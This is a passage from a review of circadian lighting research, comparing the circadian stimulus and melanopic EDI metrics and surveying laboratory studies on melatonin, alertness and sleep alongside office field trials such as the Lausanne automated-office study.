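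Other laboratories have had less clear results. *Second International Workshop on Circadian and Neurophysiological Photoreception* (Price, 2023) describes two tests that specialists discussed at a 2019 meeting in Manchester. John Hanifin added yellow-green light at 560 nanometers to blue light at 460 and blue-green light at 500. Melatonin suppression tended to fall, as the theory predicts, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Debra Skene reported that adding red light at 627 nanometers to light at 479 nanometers made no difference. Her test of the theory is weaker because the cones that oppose the blue signal respond much less to red than to yellow-green.

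The group that proposed subadditivity has repeatedly found support for it, but the only result from outside the group is ambiguous. Chronobiologists have good reason to want independent replication. *Circadian Photoentrainment in Mice and Humans* describes a 1998 report in *Science* which claimed that bright light on the skin behind the knee could shift the body clock. Two patented treatments followed, but every attempt to repeat the experiment failed.

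### Testing circadian stimulus on white lamps

Since 2005 the Lighting Research Center has run several experiments to test its own model, each with an hour of light early in the night. In 2021 Rea and colleagues compared the results with the model's predictions. The original formula gave an r² of 0.69, so it accounted for 69% of the variation in melatonin suppression between conditions. The revised formula, with CLA 2.0, raised this to 0.76.

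The old model predicted melatonin suppression well for bluish lamps but badly for warm ones. It overestimated suppression from warm LEDs that emitted light across the whole spectrum and underestimated it from warm LEDs with a gap around 480 nanometers.

In one experiment, Rohan Nagare and colleagues exposed adults and adolescents to a warm lamp (2,700 K) and a cool one (6,500 K) while each participant wore a light sensor on lensless glasses. At one setting the two lamps had almost the same circadian stimulus, 0.27 and 0.28, so they should have suppressed melatonin about equally. After an hour, the warm lamp had suppressed melatonin by 17% and the cool one by 28%. After three hours, the figures were 25% and 44%.

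These errors are also a problem for melanopic EDI. For warm light, the old formula used only melanopsin's sensitivity, and it exaggerated the difference between lamps with and without the gap at 480 nanometers. A lamp that barely stimulated melanopsin still suppressed more melatonin than the formula predicted. Something besides melanopsin therefore seems to affect melatonin suppression during an hour of warm light, whether or not the rod and cone terms that Rea and colleagues added describe it correctly.

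The revised formula reduced the warm-lamp errors, but its r² of 0.76 comes from the same experiments that had revealed those errors. A formula with extra terms usually fits better, so the improvement does not show how well the new one would predict results for untested lamps. The group tested its extension to longer exposures more rigorously. Rea and colleagues (2020) fitted a single term for duration to Nagare's data, then applied it to results from 11 other published studies. The r² was above 0.80 for every duration from half an hour to three hours except two and a half hours, for which there were too few data.

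### Brown's reanalysis and the objection to it

In *Melanopic illuminance defines the magnitude of human circadian light responses*, Timothy Brown (2020) pooled 19 experiments from many laboratories that had measured melatonin suppression, alertness or shifts of the body clock under lights of many colors, intensities and durations. He calculated how strongly each light stimulated melanopsin, the rods and each type of cone, and compared how well these quantities predicted the responses. Melanopic illuminance consistently best predicted the circadian responses, and in almost all cases it fully accounted for the differences between spectra. The responses rose from near zero to near their maximum as melanopic EDI increased from about 1 to 1,000 lx, roughly the range of daylight between civil twilight and sunrise.

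According to Price, Brown kept only experiments that resembled ordinary life in the part of the analysis that supported lighting recommendations. He left out light exposures shorter than two hours and participants whose pupils had been dilated with drugs.

Rea and colleagues object that this test is too easy because almost any broad sensitivity curve that includes short wavelengths can predict how white light suppresses melatonin. They also object that Brown made a good fit easier by letting the shape of the response curve vary between data sets. Their third objection is that his model could not fit narrow-band and white light together, as a correct model of the retina should.

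Their main point is sound. Stuart Peirson said at the Manchester meeting that the light people encounter varies about a thousandfold in intensity, while differences in spectrum change its effect by a factor of five at most. An analysis that spans very dim and very bright white light will therefore produce a strong correlation for any reasonable formula. Only lights of similar brightness and different spectra can distinguish between the formulas, and the spectra of white lamps don't differ enough to do it well.

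Brown and colleagues reply, in effect, that people in buildings spend hours under white lamps. They accept that cones contribute under some conditions, but the clearest signs of this come from exposures of less than an hour to light of a single color, with dilated pupils, which are not the conditions in offices. They find melanopic EDI reliable for exposures of an hour or more. They add that some totally blind people, without working rods or cones, still show near-complete melatonin suppression, as do people with color-vision deficiencies.

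The two sides want different things from a metric. Participants at the Manchester meeting agreed that melanopsin's sensitivity could predict the responses without being the only mechanism behind them. A good prediction is enough for a designer choosing between ordinary lamps. But a controller with five or six separately adjustable LED colors can produce spectra that no lamp on sale does, including white light with a deep gap near 480 nanometers. Brown, like everyone else, has the least evidence about such spectra.

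### Cones, duration and age

Researchers can test the role of the blue cones directly by changing only how strongly a light stimulates them. In *No evidence for an S cone contribution*, Spitschan, Lazar and colleagues (2019) did this with evening lights that differed 83-fold in how strongly they stimulated the blue cones but stimulated the other cones equally. They found no sign that the blue cones affected melatonin or alertness.

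Christine Blume, Spitschan and Cajochen tested the blue-yellow circuit directly in 2023. Sixteen volunteers each spent an hour after their usual bedtime under each of three lights that stimulated melanopsin equally. One was steady, one flickered toward blue and one toward yellow. Blume's team found no conclusive evidence that the lights differed in how much they suppressed melatonin, delayed the clock or disturbed sleep. With sixteen people, they could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

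In the 2022 study of long exposures to colored light, peak sensitivity drifted from the range of the blue cones to that of melanopsin. Steven Lockley told the Manchester meeting that his group had seen signs of this fading cone input as early as 2003. He suggested that a model for shorter exposures might need two or three channels, combining melanopsin with one or more cone signals.

Rea and colleagues interpret one of the earlier experiments, from 2010, differently. It compared blue light at 460 nanometers with green light at 555 nanometers, and the response to the green light faded faster. Rea and colleagues note that the green light was a much weaker stimulus by their own measure, with a maximum circadian stimulus of 0.17 against 0.55 for the blue. Nervous systems commonly get used to weak stimuli faster than to strong ones, so the green light's effect could have faded without any change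 in spectral sensitivity. Spectral sensitivity may also depend on the hour. *Preliminary evidence for a change in spectral sensitivity of the circadian system* (Figueiro, Bullough and colleagues, 2005) tested for such a change by comparing a mercury lamp at 450 lx with blue LEDs at 18 lx in two night-time sessions, but its evidence was preliminary.

An early contribution from cones may hardly matter for somebody who sits under the same lamps all evening. But people walk between rooms and turn lamps on and off, and each change may trigger that contribution again.

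Most of the volunteers in these experiments were young. In 2024 Raymond Najjar and colleagues gave younger and older adults an hour of colored light at night. Melanopsin alone explained the younger group's melatonin suppression, with peak sensitivity near 485 nanometers. For the older group, the best model also included cones, and sensitivity peaked near 500 nanometers. The workshop recommendations published by Brown and colleagues cover healthy adults up to age 55, so the evidence behind them does not extend to lighting control in a care home.

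### How much people differ

Whichever formula is right, it predicts the response of an average person. In *High sensitivity and interindividual variability* (2019), Phillips, Vidafar and colleagues measured the same people under several levels of evening light and fitted a curve to each person's response. Half of the melatonin was suppressed at 24.6 lx for the group as a whole, at 6 lx for the most sensitive person, and at 350 lx for the least sensitive.

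The group was also sensitive to light at levels found in many living rooms. Compared with near-darkness, the nightly melatonin rise appeared to start 22 minutes later at 10 lx, 77 minutes later at 30 lx and 109 minutes later at 50 lx.

Rea and colleagues (2020) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the ambient lighting common in North American homes does not suppress melatonin even over three hours, though long use of bright screens can. In their data, the dimmest settings were at least 40 lx, and after three hours the warm lamp had suppressed melatonin by 6% and the cool one by 8%. Phillips and colleagues found 50% suppression at a lower light level. Neither CLA nor melanopic EDI can explain a difference this large, because both groups measured indoor light levels and the spectrum could account for only a small part of the difference.

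Earlier light, which neither metric includes, is one possible explanation. Rea and colleagues suggest that the protocol Phillips's team used contributed to the spread between people. At the Manchester meeting, Luc Schlangen described a related result in which light in the early evening reduced the effect of later light. If this is right, a controller that measures only the light in the current room lacks an input as important as the spectrum. A light meter also can't measure the occupant's sensitivity. A limit of 25 lx would leave the most sensitive of Phillips's volunteers with very little melatonin, while making the least sensitive read in dim light for almost no benefit.

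### Evening light and measured sleep

People care about evening melatonin mostly because they care about sleep. *Influence of evening light exposure on polysomnographically assessed night-time sleep* (Cajochen, Stefani and colleagues, 2022) reviews laboratory studies that used electrodes to record sleep after evening light. Of 440 articles, 12 studies qualified, covering 20 lighting conditions.

People took an average of 4.5 minutes longer to fall asleep after the brighter light, but in half of the 20 conditions they fell asleep as quickly or faster. The pooled effect was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.88, so the data are compatible with no effect. The intervals for deep sleep and for sleep efficiency (the share of time in bed spent asleep) also included zero. Cajochen and colleagues concluded that there was no clear evidence that a single evening of light alters sleep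 measured this way.

Conditions with higher melanopic EDI were associated with a longer time to fall asleep (r = 0.59) and lower sleep efficiency (r = −0.66), but not with less deep sleep. Much of this pattern comes from the very bright conditions. In the four conditions above 1,000 lx of melanopic EDI, people took about 11 minutes longer to fall asleep on average. In the nine below 100 lx, the average was about half a minute, most of which came from a single study. Home lighting averages about 18 lx in the three hours before bed, according to a field study that Cajochen and colleagues cite. The results for sleep latency were also markedly lopsided across studies, which can be a sign that small studies without an effect went unpublished.

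This is weak support for a controller that dims a living room from 20 lx to 10 lx to help its occupants fall asleep that night. Dimming could still have a slower benefit. The analysis excluded studies that repeated the light over several evenings, and most of the nine studies that Cajochen and colleagues set aside had found shifts of the body clock along with changes in sleep. If those shifts build up, they may matter more than the effect on any single night.

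### Melatonin as a stand-in for the clock

Melatonin suppression became the standard measure partly for convenience. Rea, Figueiro and colleagues (2010), in *Circadian light*, say they based their definition on it largely because the data already existed. They also chose it because light affects the pineal gland mainly through the body's master clock, so a fall in melatonin shows that a signal has reached the clock. Researchers cannot measure this directly by placing electrodes in the clock of a healthy volunteer.

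Jamie Zeitzer, a sleep researcher at Stanford University, thinks this proves too little. In his presentation *How do current circadian metrics relate to physiology?*, he lists what lighting is supposed to improve, including alertness, mood, sleep and long-term health, and then adds that "we don't actually care about the acute impact of melatonin suppression". A temporary dip in the hormone matters only as a proxy for something else. By his account, anyone using circadian stimulus has to assume that every other outcome follows the same rules as melatonin suppression, and anyone using melanopic EDI has to assume that melanopsin alone drives all the outcomes.

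Zeitzer cites three experiments in which light shifted the clock without suppressing melatonin. One used red light, another a sequence of brief flashes, and a third intermittent light. He attributes the results to timing. Melatonin suppression needs continuous light, and the hormone returns to its normal level soon after the lamp goes off. The clock responds most strongly at the start of an exposure and can add up brief pulses, even flashes lasting milliseconds. He takes this as a sign that cones, which react quickly, affect the clock more than they affect melatonin.

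Light can also suppress more melatonin without shifting the body clock further. Bessman and colleagues describe an experiment with white light at about 130 lx in which a very blue 17,000 K lamp suppressed more melatonin and made people feel more alert than a 4,000 K lamp, but did not delay their clocks any more.

Other evidence, some of it from Zeitzer himself, suggests that melatonin suppression and clock shifts respond to light in similar ways. Thapan and colleagues warned in 2001 that their action spectrum might not hold for clock shifts, but they cited an experiment by Zeitzer's group in which suppression and clock shifts rose with brightness along similar curves. The 2022 study of long exposures to colored light found that both responses peaked at similar wavelengths. Brown's reanalysis found that melanopic illuminance was also the best predictor of clock shifts. Most of this evidence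 comes from hours of steady light. Under those conditions, melatonin suppression is a fair guide to which of two lamps sends the clock a stronger signal, but it does not show how far the clock will move. It is a poor guide when the light comes in bursts.

All of these experiments expose people to light in the evening or at night, when it delays the clock. The office controller at eight in the morning is usually meant to advance the clock, and there is much less laboratory evidence on that. In March 2026 López-Velasco and colleagues reviewed the experiments that had looked for an advance on the same day as the light, and found five papers. The association between melanopic EDI and the size of the advance was positive but not statistically significant (r = 0.51, p = 0.06).

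In the most systematic of these experiments, eleven men received three hours of light starting an hour after they woke. At about 470 and 940 lx of melanopic EDI, melatonin did not rise significantly earlier that evening. It rose 15 minutes earlier at about 1,900 lx and 27 minutes earlier at 7,500 lx, a level few offices could reach with lamps. Smaller shifts might add up over a week of mornings, but these one-day experiments could not detect that. In another study, an hour of very bright light advanced participants' body clocks by 11 minutes on average, though about a third shifted slightly later.

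A controller that aims to limit melatonin suppression can go wrong even if its formula for suppression is perfect. Suppose it must keep predicted suppression in an apartment below a set level each evening. It could meet that limit with dim lamps in the living room and a few minutes of bright light whenever someone goes into the kitchen, because melatonin would recover after each visit. If Zeitzer is right about how the body clock adds up short exposures, the residents would still go to sleep later every night.

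## Daytime laboratory experiments on alertness, thinking and sleep

Light at noon can suppress very little melatonin because the body makes almost none then. In *Bright Light Increases Alertness and Not Cortisol in Healthy Men*, Lok, Woelders and colleagues (2022) took hourly saliva samples from young men who spent three days under either dim light (6 lux) or bright light (1,300 lux). Bright light sharply reduced melatonin during the biological night but made no difference to it at the hours when the body makes none.

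If daytime light makes people more alert, it must therefore do so other than by suppressing melatonin. *Effects of Daytime Electric Light Exposure on Human Alertness* (Siraji, Kalavally and colleagues, 2022) suggests that light might act through the light-sensing ganglion cells, which send signals to brain areas that govern sleep and arousal. These include the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells that promotes wakefulness. Light might also reduce the pressure to sleep. Both routes could respond to different wavelengths and amounts of light than melatonin suppression does, so a designer can't assume that the night-time curves apply during the day.

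Researchers have to measure something else, and they have mostly chosen four kinds of outcome. People rate their own sleepiness, often on the nine-point Karolinska scale. In the psychomotor vigilance task, they spend five or ten minutes pressing a button as fast as they can whenever a signal appears. Electrodes on the scalp record brain waves, some of which slow down when a person is drowsy. Harder tests tax memory or self-control, such as the n-back task, in which a person decides whether the letter on the screen matches the one shown a set number of letters earlier. All of these are more closely related to how people function during a working day than a saliva sample is.

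### Brightness and spectrum across 150 studies

In *Non-Image-Forming Effects of Daytime Electric Light Exposure in Humans*, Lasauskaite, Wüst and colleagues (2025) gathered 150 studies published by March 2023, with 5,401 healthy volunteers, most aged 18 to 30. They ran 43 meta-analyses, each combining several studies into one estimate, and presented the 17 that drew on more than ten studies. Seven of these compared brighter with dimmer light, and the other ten compared light with more and less power at short, bluish wavelengths.

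In the table, r measures the strength of an effect, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a perfect relationship). A positive r means the effect was in the direction the researchers predicted, such as faster responses or less sleepiness.

| Outcome | Brighter light: r | p | More short-wavelength light: r | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain waves linked to alertness | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Sleepiness (self-rated) | 0.11 | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
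| Response time | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Heart rate and its variability | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.70 |
| Vitality (self-rated) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Mood (self-rated) | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.79 |
| Own performance (self-rated) | – | – | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Comfort (self-rated) | – | – | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Tension (self-rated) | – | – | −0.04 | 0.23 |

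Brightness had a statistically significant effect on three outcomes and spectrum on none. The three effects are small. An r of 0.11 for sleepiness means that if one person sat under the brighter light and another under the dimmer, the person in brighter light would be less sleepy about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For response time, the figure is about 53%. Seventeen tests at the usual threshold would produce about one false positive even if light had no effect, and none of the three results would remain significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests.

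In the table, the estimated effect of spectrum on response time is slightly larger than that of brightness. It is not statistically significant because the spectral studies disagree more, which leaves a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.20. The table therefore does not quite show that only brightness matters by day. The evidence on sleepiness is firmer. Across 33 studies, the interval for the effect of spectrum is −0.01 to 0.09, so if bluer light does make people feel less sleepy by day, the effect is very small.

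Many of the original papers described their lights poorly, some only as "cool white" or "room light", so Lasauskaite and colleagues recorded which condition was brighter or bluer but not by how much. A comparison of 0 with 40 lux counted the same as one of 100 with 10,000 lux. The results can therefore suggest that more light helps, but a lighting designer can't learn from them how much is enough. The researchers also had to analyze experiments that tested the same people under several lights as if each light had been tested on different people, which they warn may distort the effects.

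They checked this by repeating the analysis with only the 49 studies that really had used separate groups. The pattern reversed, with no significant effect of brightness but an association between bluer light and faster responses (r = 0.24, p = 0.03). That was the only significant result in 29 analyses, and the studies behind it varied enormously, so it is weak evidence for blue light. The reversal does show how much the main finding depends on the analysts' choices.

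Lasauskaite and colleagues nonetheless conclude that people should have both brighter light and light with more short wavelengths during the day. Their results give some support for brighter light, but none of their ten main analyses supports the advice about spectrum.

### What a count of studies adds

Siraji and colleagues had earlier reviewed 59 studies, many of which are also in the larger set. They judged the experiments too varied to pool, so they counted how many found a benefit, separating morning from afternoon. Bright white light made people feel more alert in 11 of 17 morning studies and 8 of 14 afternoon ones. For light rich in short wavelengths, the counts were 9 of 19 and 6 of 11. Objective measures of alertness improved less often. Under bright white light, they improved in only 5 of 16 morning studies and 2 of 8 afternoon ones.

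These counts look more encouraging for blue-rich light than the pooled estimates do, especially for reaction times on the cognitive tests, which improved in 7 of 10 afternoon studies. But counting significant results is a poor way to detect small effects. An experiment with two separate groups would need about 300 people in each to have a good chance of finding an effect on sleepiness as small as the pooled one. The studies in Siraji and colleagues' review averaged 35 people in total. Testing everyone under both lights reduces the number needed, but with samples this small, the count of significant results depends partly on chance and partly on which results journals published.

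Fourteen studies in the review described their spectra well enough to calculate the ratio of melanopic EDI to lux, which makes them the most useful for the dispute over metrics. Light with a high ratio improved reaction times in three of ten comparisons, and in all three it was also brighter than the light it was compared with. It improved accuracy in one of eleven comparisons. In that well-designed experiment, by Grant and colleagues, both lights gave 50 lux at the eye and the ratios were 0.90 and 0.48, so only the spectrum could explain the difference. The participants, however, were young adults whom the researchers had kept moderately short of sleep, and they spent eight hours under the light.

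### Red light that worked as well as blue

If melanopsin drives daytime alertness, light that barely stimulates it should do little. A group at the University of Bergen in Norway tested something close to this prediction. Bjerrum, Visted and colleagues (2025), in *Light of both high and low melanopic illuminance improves alertness and attention*, analyzed results from 39 adults aged 18 to 28, who each came to a windowless laboratory on four mornings. After an hour in dim light they spent about two hours, from nine to eleven, under one of four conditions:

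- blue light with a melanopic EDI of about 1,440 lx
- red light with a melanopic EDI of about 4 lx
- bright, bluish white light with a melanopic EDI of about 1,160 lx
- dim white light from the computer screens alone, with a melanopic EDI of about 10 lx

The blue and red lights delivered the same number of photons. Participants did a five-minute vigilance task three times in each session. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses in advance.

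People responded faster under blue light (304 milliseconds on average) and red light (305) than in dim light (319). Lapses, meaning responses slower than half a second, fell from about 1.5 per test in dim light to 0.9 under either color. Red light also sped up people's fastest responses. Bright white light, which most resembles what a circadian lighting system would deliver, reduced lapses slightly, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People slowed down over the morning under every light.

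The red light stimulated melanopsin less than the dim light did, so melanopsin can't explain the red light's advantage. But the red light was bright, at about 560 lux, and cones respond strongly to light like that, so they may have produced the effect. The blue light's advantage could still come from melanopsin. To separate the receptors' effects, the researchers would have needed metamers, lights that look the same but stimulate melanopsin differently, and their lamps couldn't produce them. Bjerrum and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by de Zeeuw and colleagues that did use metamers by day and found an effect on objective sleepiness, so melanopsin may well play some part.

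The volunteers could see that the room was red, so their expectations may have affected the results. Bjerrum and colleagues doubt that expectation alone explains their findings, because few people have heard that red light sharpens attention. The weak result for bright white light supports them, since that is the light people would most expect to wake them up. But sitting in a room lit in a single color is strange, and the strangeness may itself be rousing. An office worker would get used to the light, so that effect would probably fade.

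The volunteers had also slept only about 6.2 hours a night before the sessions, and some may still have been groggy when testing began. Any benefit of light at half past nine may therefore be limited to tired students.

### Bright days and the following sleep

Wellbeing includes sleep as well as how people feel and function during the day, and bright light during the day might improve sleep even if it hardly changes alertness. This is hard to test because bright light can also shift the body clock, which itself changes sleep.

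The Dutch experiment with 6 and 1,300 lux used a technique called forced desynchrony to get around the problem. Eight healthy men aged 20 to 30 lived in an isolation unit on 18-hour days, with 13 hours awake and five in bed. The body clock cannot follow a day this short and keeps to its own cycle of about 24 hours. Over four of these short days, which add up to three ordinary ones, the men woke and slept at different times of day, so the researchers could separate the effect of the body clock from that of hours awake. Each man completed the routine twice, once under each light, at least three weeks apart.

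Lok, Woelders and colleagues (2022), in *Bright Light During Wakefulness Improves Sleep Quality in Healthy Men*, had complete sleep recordings from six of the men. After bright waking hours, their sleep contained more delta power, the slow brain waves that mark deep sleep. Total time in each sleep stage showed no overall effect of light. The men lay awake less after bright light and rated their sleep better, mainly when they went to bed during the biological day, when their body clocks were promoting wakefulness. These benefits would therefore be more relevant to a nurse who sleeps during the day than to an office worker who sleeps at night.

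The researchers suggest that bright light either makes sleep pressure build up faster or prevents brief, unnoticed naps that would relieve it. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Siraji and colleagues that daytime light keeps people alert by reducing sleep pressure. If light reduced sleep pressure, people should sleep less deeply afterwards. Preventing naps would explain both the alertness and the deeper sleep, and thirteen hours at 6 lux with no exercise is likely to make people doze off. If this explanation is right, the benefit depends on how drowsy people were to begin with.

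The same men reacted faster in bright light, at every clock time and however long they had been awake, but they did not feel more alert during the hours corresponding to an ordinary day. Expectation is unlikely to explain the faster reactions, because men who expected bright light to wake them up would presumably have said that it had. However, eight men are too few to rule out a modest change in how alert they felt. Lok and colleagues chose that number based on an earlier study, which found an effect on sleepiness roughly eight times as large as the later meta-analysis did. If Lok and colleagues' finding is right, a worker could benefit from bright light without noticing.

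Neither result helps to choose between metrics. Both conditions used white fluorescent tubes, so the bright one had over 200 times the lux of the dim one and about 200 times the melanopic content. The experiment also doesn't show what a lighting controller would achieve by moving from 300 to 500 lux, because it compared six lux, which is far below any office level, with roughly the light at a seat by a window.

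Daylight is a natural place to look for a stronger effect. Yang, Hut and Lok's *Causal Influence of Daytime Sunlight on Sleep Architecture and Next-Day Alertness* describes an experiment in which ten people took three-hour afternoon walks in goggles, with or without gray filters that dimmed the sunlight but left its spectrum unchanged. The researchers note that the causal effects of sunlight on sleep remain largely unexplored in real-world settings.

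### When the brightest setting is not the best

Most daytime experiments compare two light levels, which can show only whether more light is better. In *Non-linear effects of evening light exposure on cognitive performance*, Reitmayer, Kobas and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Munich tested 16 people, one of whom they later excluded, at four levels, with melanopic EDIs of 1, 10, 70 and 595 lx. Each session lasted about five hours, began no earlier than four in the afternoon and ended near the person's usual bedtime, so this was mainly an evening experiment. Every half hour, participants took a vigilance task and a 2-back memory task, then rated their sleepiness and how demanding the work felt.

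The best setting depended on the task. Reactions were fastest at 595 lx. Memory was most accurate at 70 lx and significantly less accurate at 595 lx. People also felt least sleepy and found the work least demanding at 70 lx. Reitmayer and colleagues relate this to the Yerkes-Dodson law, an old idea in psychology that performance improves with arousal up to a point and then declines, with the decline starting at lower arousal for difficult tasks.

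That explanation fits the memory scores better than the reaction times. People also reacted quickly at 1 lx, where they felt sleepiest, and more slowly at 10 and 70 lx, whereas the arousal explanation predicts slower reactions at 1 lx than at 10 or 70 lx. The researchers also restricted the use of bright screens in the two dimmer settings, so people may have spent the time between tests differently there. The ratio of melanopic EDI to lux was fairly similar in all but the dimmest setting, so the experiment tested the amount of light and not its spectrum.

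Results from the hours before bed can't set a limit for daytime light, and the daytime evidence on dose is thin. Bjerrum and colleagues cite an experiment by Smolders and colleagues in which people spent an hour under white light at levels from about 14 to 1,000 lx of melanopic EDI. It found no clear relationship between dose and alertness. Among the bright-light studies that Siraji and colleagues reviewed, those in which accuracy improved used at least 1,000 lux at the eye, which is more than most offices provide. These results don't single out the 250 lx of melanopic EDI that Brown and colleagues recommend for the day. There is also no laboratory evidence that people think best at the brightest setting, which a controller that simply maximizes light would use.

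### What a daytime objective can claim

On this evidence, a designer could reasonably program a controller to keep daytime light well above dim levels. She could expect young, healthy people to react a little faster and feel a little less sleepy, with more benefit for those who slept badly, but she could not promise more accurate work or a better mood. Deeper sleep is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from six men.

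She has much less reason to pay for a change of spectrum, which matters because a controller can meet a melanopic target by changing the spectrum alone. By Lowry's ratios, a melanopic EDI of 250 lx takes about 660 lux at the eye from the 3,000 K LED and about 410 from the 4,000 K one. A controller running the warm lamp at 410 lux can reach 250 lx either by raising the light or by switching to the cooler lamp at the same brightness. If its objective includes the cost of electricity, it will switch lamps. Both solutions score the same on the metric, but any support from the daytime experiments is mostly for the brighter room. After the switch, people might be no more alert than before, and some would dislike the light, even though the controller would record its target as met.

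## Field trials, wearable sensors and population studies

Laboratory researchers control the light people see before, during and after a test, but office workers cross a sunny car park, eat lunch by a window and go home to lamps their employer doesn't control. A metric that predicts responses in the laboratory may therefore predict very little in a building. In *Position Statement on Integrative Lighting*, Ticleanu (2026) quotes the lighting researcher Peter Boyce's warning that the further an outcome is from light's direct effects on the body, the more likely something else is to interfere. Melatonin is close to those direct effects, sleep quality is further away, and health over ten years is further still.

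### An automated office in Lausanne

Few trials have put an automated lighting controller in a working office and taken hormone samples from the occupants. Benedetti, Maierová and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized office lighting advances melatonin phase and peripheral heat loss prior bedtime*, ran such a trial in two daylit offices at a Swiss university. In one, software adjusted the blinds and electric lights to provide plenty of light in the morning and less toward evening. In the other, people controlled the blinds and lights by hand. Thirty-four healthy adults, average age 23, spent five consecutive workdays in each office, after a week of regular sleep at home each time.

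A fixed sensor at eye height beside the desk recorded an average of 1,177 lux in the automated room and 858 lux in the ordinary one. For the 18 participants with spectral measurements, the mean melanopic EDI was 931 lux in the automated room and 730 lux in the ordinary one.

The team measured melatonin and cortisol in saliva. They also taped sensors to the skin to track the warming of the hands and feet that precedes sleep, as the body sheds heat. The table gives times in hours and minutes after the midpoint of each person's usual sleep, which was around 4 a.m.

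| Outcome | Automated room | Ordinary room | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melatonin rises in the evening | 16:40 | 17:05 | 0.048 |
| Melatonin falls in the morning | 4:56 | 5:02 | 0.62 |
| Hands and feet warm in the evening | 18:36 | 18:56 | 0.10 |
| Hands and feet cool in the morning | 3:34 | 3:53 | 0.011 |

Cortisol and the timing and length of sleep did not differ between the rooms. The sleep result is weak evidence, because the researchers had asked everyone to keep within half an hour of their usual bedtime. They expect longer use of the system to bring sleep forward, but this trial couldn't show that. Participants also rated their mood, wellbeing and visual comfort, which are closer to the target than any hormone level, but the paper covers only the biological measures.

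The melatonin result is fragile. By the clock, melatonin rose only 13 minutes earlier in the automated week, at 20:54 instead of 21:07. The other 12 minutes come from measuring relative to each person's usual sleep, which happened to be slightly later before that week. This is a sensible way to compare body clocks, but here it nearly doubles the effect. The p-value of 0.048 would also not be significant after correction for the four outcomes in the table. And participants gave their evening samples at home, under whatever lamps they had on. Their evening light averaged 131 lux in the automated week and 172 in the ordinary one. That difference was not statistically significant, but brighter evenings would delay melatonin, so it could explain some of the result.

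The bigger limitation is that the rooms were so similar. Both had desks next to the windows. The ordinary room's average melanopic EDI was already almost three times the recommended 250 lx, and the automated room's was 28% higher. The response curves from night-time experiments are fairly flat at such levels, so a controller that adds this little should have little effect. The Lausanne result was positive, but no result from these rooms could have settled whether the controller would help in a dim office.

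Light sensors on participants' glasses showed even less contrast between the two rooms than the desk sensor did. During office hours they recorded 1,018 lux in the automated room and 1,036 in the ordinary one, and over the whole waking day 650 and 675. Benedetti and colleagues think gaze direction and head movements explain part of the gap between the desk sensor and the glasses. After seeing the graphs, they analyzed the morning separately and found a difference, with 1,231 lux in the automated week and 973 in the ordinary one. Participants also received half of their day's light about 50 minutes earlier in the automated week.

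If the shift in melatonin is real, it probably came from getting light earlier in the day rather than from getting more of it, which would fit the phase response curve. The results also show that a controller's logs can misrepresent the light people receive. A system that relied on the desk sensor would have reported an increase of over a quarter in melanopic light, while the occupants' glasses recorded no increase over the day.

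The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the software either, because the two rooms also differed in their optics. The automated room had a system of reflectors that carries daylight deeper inside. In the ordinary room, the researchers covered part of that system, and people controlled the light with a switch and a blind.

### Office trials with smaller budgets

In windowless rooms, daylight can't swamp the light from the lamps. Son (2025), in *Effects of LED Versus Fluorescent Task Lighting on Sleep Quality*, studied 32 employees of a hospitality company in Colorado who worked in a hotel basement. Each used a 4,000 K LED desk lamp for one week and a 4,100 K fluorescent one for another, with a week in between. Half the group started with the LED. The overhead lights stayed off. At the eye, the LED gave a melanopic EDI of about 220 lx and the fluorescent lamp about 180 lx.

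People reported better sleep in the LED week. Their average score on the Pittsburgh Sleep Quality Index was 4.53 with the LED and 5.44 with the fluorescent lamp (p = 0.004). Lower scores on this questionnaire are better, and scores above 5 suggest poor sleep. They also rated their sleep higher in daily diaries. They reported sleeping about ten minutes longer, but this difference was not statistically significant.

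These are moderate effects from a tiny change in light. In Lausanne a difference of about 200 lx left measured sleep unchanged, whereas in the basement 40 lx improved reported sleep by half a standard deviation. Light might matter more at low levels, where the response curves are steeper. But all the basement outcomes were self-reported, and the lamps differed in kind as well as in melanopic content. People may have responded to something else about the lamps, or to what they expected from a newer one. Son lists the lack of objective measures among the study's limitations. A trial that used wrist monitors as well as questionnaires could distinguish between these explanations.

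The two trials available to the British lighting profession in 2020 were weaker. In one, *Light, entrainment and alertness*, Mariana Figueiro and colleagues gave office workers desk lights that changed from blue in the morning to white around midday and red in the afternoon. The other was a British study of circadian lighting by the Building Research Establishment (BRE) and the Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE). Ticleanu, who wrote up the British study, says that neither trial gave statistically conclusive results. He still concludes that well-timed changes of spectrum can influence the body clock and alertness in line with established biology, which is a generous reading of inconclusive data. His other conclusion, that people in the same space receive very different amounts of light, is safer, and data from the Lausanne glasses support it.

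In a 2018 systematic review for the Cochrane Collaboration, *Workplace lighting for improving alertness and mood in daytime workers*, Pachito, Eckeli and colleagues found only five studies good enough to include, with 282 participants in total. Two of these, neither randomized, suggested that cool-white light made people more alert than standard lighting did, but the reviewers rated that evidence as low quality. They found no studies comparing different levels of illuminance, although the level is the first thing a controller has to set.

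*Associations Between Daytime Light Exposure and Mood, Vitality, Work Efficiency, and Sleep* (2025) was an observational study of 15 office workers who wore light sensors for three weeks and answered questionnaires four times a day. They reported more vitality after half an hour above 250 lx, and they fell asleep faster after days with more time above that level. The study did not assign light exposure, so the link with vitality may exist because people who already feel energetic are more likely to go for a walk or sit by a window.

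### Daylight against a standard office lamp

The most impressive physiological result from a trial during office hours is that daylight improved blood sugar control. *Natural daylight during office hours improves glucose control and whole-body substrate metabolism* (Harmsen, 2025) reports a randomized crossover trial in which 13 people with type 2 diabetes spent four and a half days under daylight from windows and four and a half under constant electric light. Their blood sugar was in the normal range about 51% of the time under daylight, compared with 43% under electric light, and they burned more fat relative to carbohydrate under daylight. Muscle cells that the researchers grew from biopsies also kept an earlier rhythm after the daylight condition.

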